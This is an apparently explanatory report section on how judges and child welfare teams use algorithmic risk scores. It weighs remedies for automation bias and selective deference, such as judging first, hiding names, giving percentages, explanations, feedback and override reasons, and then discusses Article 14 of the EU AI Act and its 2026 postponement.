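The evidence is mixed on whether having people form a view before they see a score reduces its influence. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, lay people who answered first ended up closer to the tool's estimate than those who saw it at once. This is the opposite of the intended effect, though it also suggests that people don't always stick to their first answer. The child welfare teams in Douglas County were supposed to reach a view before opening the score, and high scores changed their decision in only two cases.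 But no teams were randomly assigned to open the score first, so the order may not be the reason.

Judging first can also encourage double counting. Judge Cole's 20 percent already reflects the defendant's record, and a score that arrives afterwards looks like a second opinion even though it uses the same record. The alternative is to start with the score and adjust it only for facts that the tool leaves out. If the score puts the risk at 43 percent and the police report describes a threat that doubles the odds, the odds rise from 0.75 to 1.5, or 60 percent. This counts the record once, but the judge may anchor on the score. People may also still go above the score because of a long record that the tool has already counted, as Green and Chen's participants did.

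Even if writing down a risk estimate before seeing the score doesn't improve a judge's decision, it would let researchers see how much the judge's estimate changed afterward, which court records almost never show.

### Hiding names and other traits

If officials read the same score differently because of a stereotype, a court could hide the traits that trigger the stereotype. This is easiest where judges work from a paper file, as in the four Utah counties. It is harder when the defendant is in the room, and even with the name removed, an address may reveal much of the same information.

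In the Dutch experiments with teachers, the teacher with a Moroccan name had a slight disadvantage among citizens and an advantage among civil servants. Hiding names might have removed both effects, but nobody tested this.

Hiding race would probably have done little to narrow the racial gap that followed Kentucky's 2011 law, because most of that gap came from differences between judges. It could have done more only if it had also changed how judges in racially mixed counties thought about their defendants in general. It also would not have stopped people from counting a long criminal record twice.

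Some traits also matter for legitimate reasons. A judge who can't see that a defendant is 18 can't treat youth as a reason for mercy, but the risk score will still include the points added for being young.

### Probabilities in place of labels

A judge who sees a percentage instead of a label such as "moderate" doesn't have to guess how common the predicted event is, and she has less room to read the score as confirmation of what she already thought. For example, a judge might set money bail when she thinks the risk is above 50 percent, and assume that "high risk" means about 70 percent. If the true figure is 35 percent, seeing it could change her decision.

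Numbered scales can mislead in the same way as words. COMPAS displays its results as bars on a scale of one to ten, and a reader could easily mistake an 8 for an 80 percent chance. In Douglas County, the screen showed both the score and the predicted probability, but the teams never discussed the probability. A percentage may therefore need to replace the score rather than appear next to it.

Replacing labels with percentages doesn't solve the other problems. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw probabilities but still gave the AI too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own reading. A precise figure may also make an uncertain prediction look more reliable, or seem to describe the individual when it describes people with similar answers. Neither the Kentucky research nor the Dane County trial compared percentages with labels, so they can't show how much the switch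 would change judges' decisions.

### Explanations of the score

An explanation can show the facts that went into a score or how much each fact counted. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the first kind when it rejected Loomis's complaint about secrecy. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He could check whether those answers were right, but he couldn't see how much each one counted toward his score.

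Showing judges how many points each factor adds to a score could help them avoid double counting. Of Daniel Hale's 13 points on the Kentucky checklist, 11 come from his open case, his missed court date and his old conviction. A judge who has already considered these facts would see that only the two points for his unverified address are new to her. She might also notice a mistake in the addition. Judges in Virginia could see how many points came from a defendant's age and decide whether to punish someone more severely for being young.

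Tests of explanations have been less encouraging. When Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police officers reasons for the AI's advice, the officers still put more trust in advice that matched their own judgment. Explanations can also give people material for selective criticism, like that of the caseworkers in Douglas County.

### Training and feedback

Training can correct a false belief about a tool, such as the belief that its score reflects the latest allegation, but people may still apply the correction unevenly. Douglas County's workers had learned what their tool left out, but they mentioned it only when they disagreed with the score. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, learning the AI's accuracy had little effect on how people changed their estimates.

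Feedback on past cases had no detectable effect in the small study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. It had only a small effect in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, even when combined with payment. Radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's flags as they gained experience, but they may not have been learning when to trust it.

Judges also get lopsided feedback, because they hear about releases that go wrong. A court could regularly send each judge a summary of outcomes for everyone they released at each score. Suppose Judge Grant remembers three low-risk defendants who were back in court within a month. The summary might show that he had released 60 low-risk defendants and that 54 of them had no new arrest and missed no court date. It couldn't show what the people he jailed would have done, but estimates from other judges' decisions could fill part of that gap. Researchers could test the summaries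 by sending them to a random half of judges and comparing the two groups' later decisions.

### Written reasons for overrides

When judges must explain an override, they have to think about why the score is wrong or why risk isn't the main concern. The requirement also makes following the recommendation the easier choice. In Albright's inequality, Judge Allen sets money bail when the risk is above 25 percent. If writing a reason costs him the equivalent of 0.05*D*, he sets it only when

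*p* × 2*D* > 0.5*D* + 0.05*D*,

which raises his threshold to 27.5 percent. He will now follow a recommendation of release for a few borderline defendants even though his view of them hasn't changed. If the recommendation had been to set bail, the same requirement would have made him stricter.

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to give a reason for overriding a new recommendation, but "flight risk" was enough. McKay reports that judges' decisions changed although the predictions had not. The requirement and the recommendation were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. Even in Allegheny County, where an override needed a supervisor's approval, hotline workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled for investigation.

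Wisconsin instead requires judges who use COMPAS to give independent reasons for the sentence. In a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to also put meaningful reasoning about the tool itself on the record. If judges had to do that whether or not they agreed with the score, agreeing would be no easier than disagreeing. It would take more time, though, and judges deciding in a phone call of a few minutes might use a stock phrase.

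Reasons are more useful if someone checks them against outcomes. If the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had recorded "no phone" as their reason for detaining someone, the court could have found that lacking a phone didn't strongly predict misconduct and told the judges.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of this possible tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that a separate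 article makes the organisation using the system responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment read about the machine's limits and made the same bail decisions anyway. Awareness is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining clear standards for when overseers recognise automation bias remains a challenge.

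The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime. The European Commission gives the example of a tool for assessing the danger to a victim of domestic violence. Another entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The list doesn't mention bail or sentencing scores by name. An AI tool that predicts reoffending for a judge plausibly falls under one of these entries, but a short checklist that an officer adds up by hand may not count as AI.

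Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these uses. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The official text sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for everything on the Annex III list, including law enforcement and the courts. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a more general duty on training. Organisations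 previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Rules against deference and selective use

Wisconsin's limits and the automation bias clause in Article 14 both target people who follow scores too readily, but an official who follows scores selectively may comply with both. The trial judge in Loomis said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings, and the state Supreme Court treated this as a reason to uphold the sentence. A judge who cites high scores when she wants to be severe but ignores low ones can give independent reasons every time and truthfully say that she often disagrees with the tool.

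If officials defer less to risk scores overall, the gap in how often they accept scores for different groups could narrow or widen. Suppose an official accepts 80 out of 100 high scores for minority defendants and 60 out of 100 equally accurate ones for everyone else. If a warning halves both figures, she accepts 40 and 30, and the gap shrinks from 20 to 10. But if the warning mainly encourages her to reject scores she already doubted, she might accept 75 and 30, and the gap grows to 45.

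Finding such a pattern requires comparing how officials respond to equally informative scores for different groups, preferably with their first judgments on record. To do this, European authorities often need data on ethnic origin, which the law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 amendment allows organisations that use high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't require them to look for it. Its preamble states that bias can come from the actions of those organisations as well as from the system.
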